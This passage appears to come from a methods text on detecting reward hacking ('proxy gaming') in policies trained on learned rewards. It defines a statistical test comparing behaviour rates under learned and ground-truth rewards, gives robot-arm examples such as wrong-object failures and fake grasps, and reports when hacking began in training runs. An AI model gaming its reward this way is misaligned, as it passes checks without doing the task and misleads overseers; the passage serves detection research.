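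2. It scores and labels the initial policy's rollouts. These give the common scale, and they show whether the reward favours any listed behaviour over the rollouts that the behaviour would replace.
3. From the same initial policy, it trains at least four policies on the learned reward and four on a ground-truth reward.
4. People label rollouts from every trained policy without knowing which reward it was trained on. The sample includes rollouts that the reward and the judge both accepted. Machine verdicts on the remaining rollouts can narrow the interval.
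5. For each behaviour, the lab calculates Δ, its rate under the learned reward minus its rate under the ground-truth reward, with an interval of h either side that allows for differences between training runs.

The lab calls the behaviour proxy gaming if Δ − h is greater than δ and the reward favours the behaviour. If Δ + h is less than δ, the experiment has ruled out an increase large enough to matter. A result in between is inconclusive, and the lab needs more training runs or more labels.

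On the drawer task in simulation, Δ for wrong-object failures was 9.2 points and h was 3.8, so Δ − h was 5.4. On the real arm, Δ was 14.2 and the lower end of the interval was 4.2. With a δ of 3 points, both results would count as gaming. With a δ of 5, only the simulated result would, although the estimate from the real arm is larger. (Luo and colleagues used three training runs per reward on the arm, one fewer than the rule asks for.)

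If the common-scale gap D is clearly above zero but no listed behaviour has increased, the lab should watch the high-reward rollouts that failed, name what the robot is doing, and count that behaviour in fresh rollouts. Counting it in the rollouts where the lab first noticed it would exaggerate the increase. Long lists of behaviours can also produce apparent increases by chance. With 20 independent behaviours, a δ of zero and no real differences, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look worse under the learned reward.

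Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in the six runs where Wang and colleagues dated its start. It tended to start earlier when answers that used the shortcut were also more likely to succeed at the task. A lab that checked only at step 100 would have caught hacking in only two of the six runs, so labs should check at several points in training.

The rule assumes that people can recognize the behaviour from what they see. If a fake grasp fools them too, Δ will be too small and the rule will fail to detect the gaming. The rule also depends on a sound ground-truth control. Without one, a behaviour that increased and that the reward favours is only suspected gaming.

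Finally, the rule can clear a reward only of the behaviours that the lab counted.
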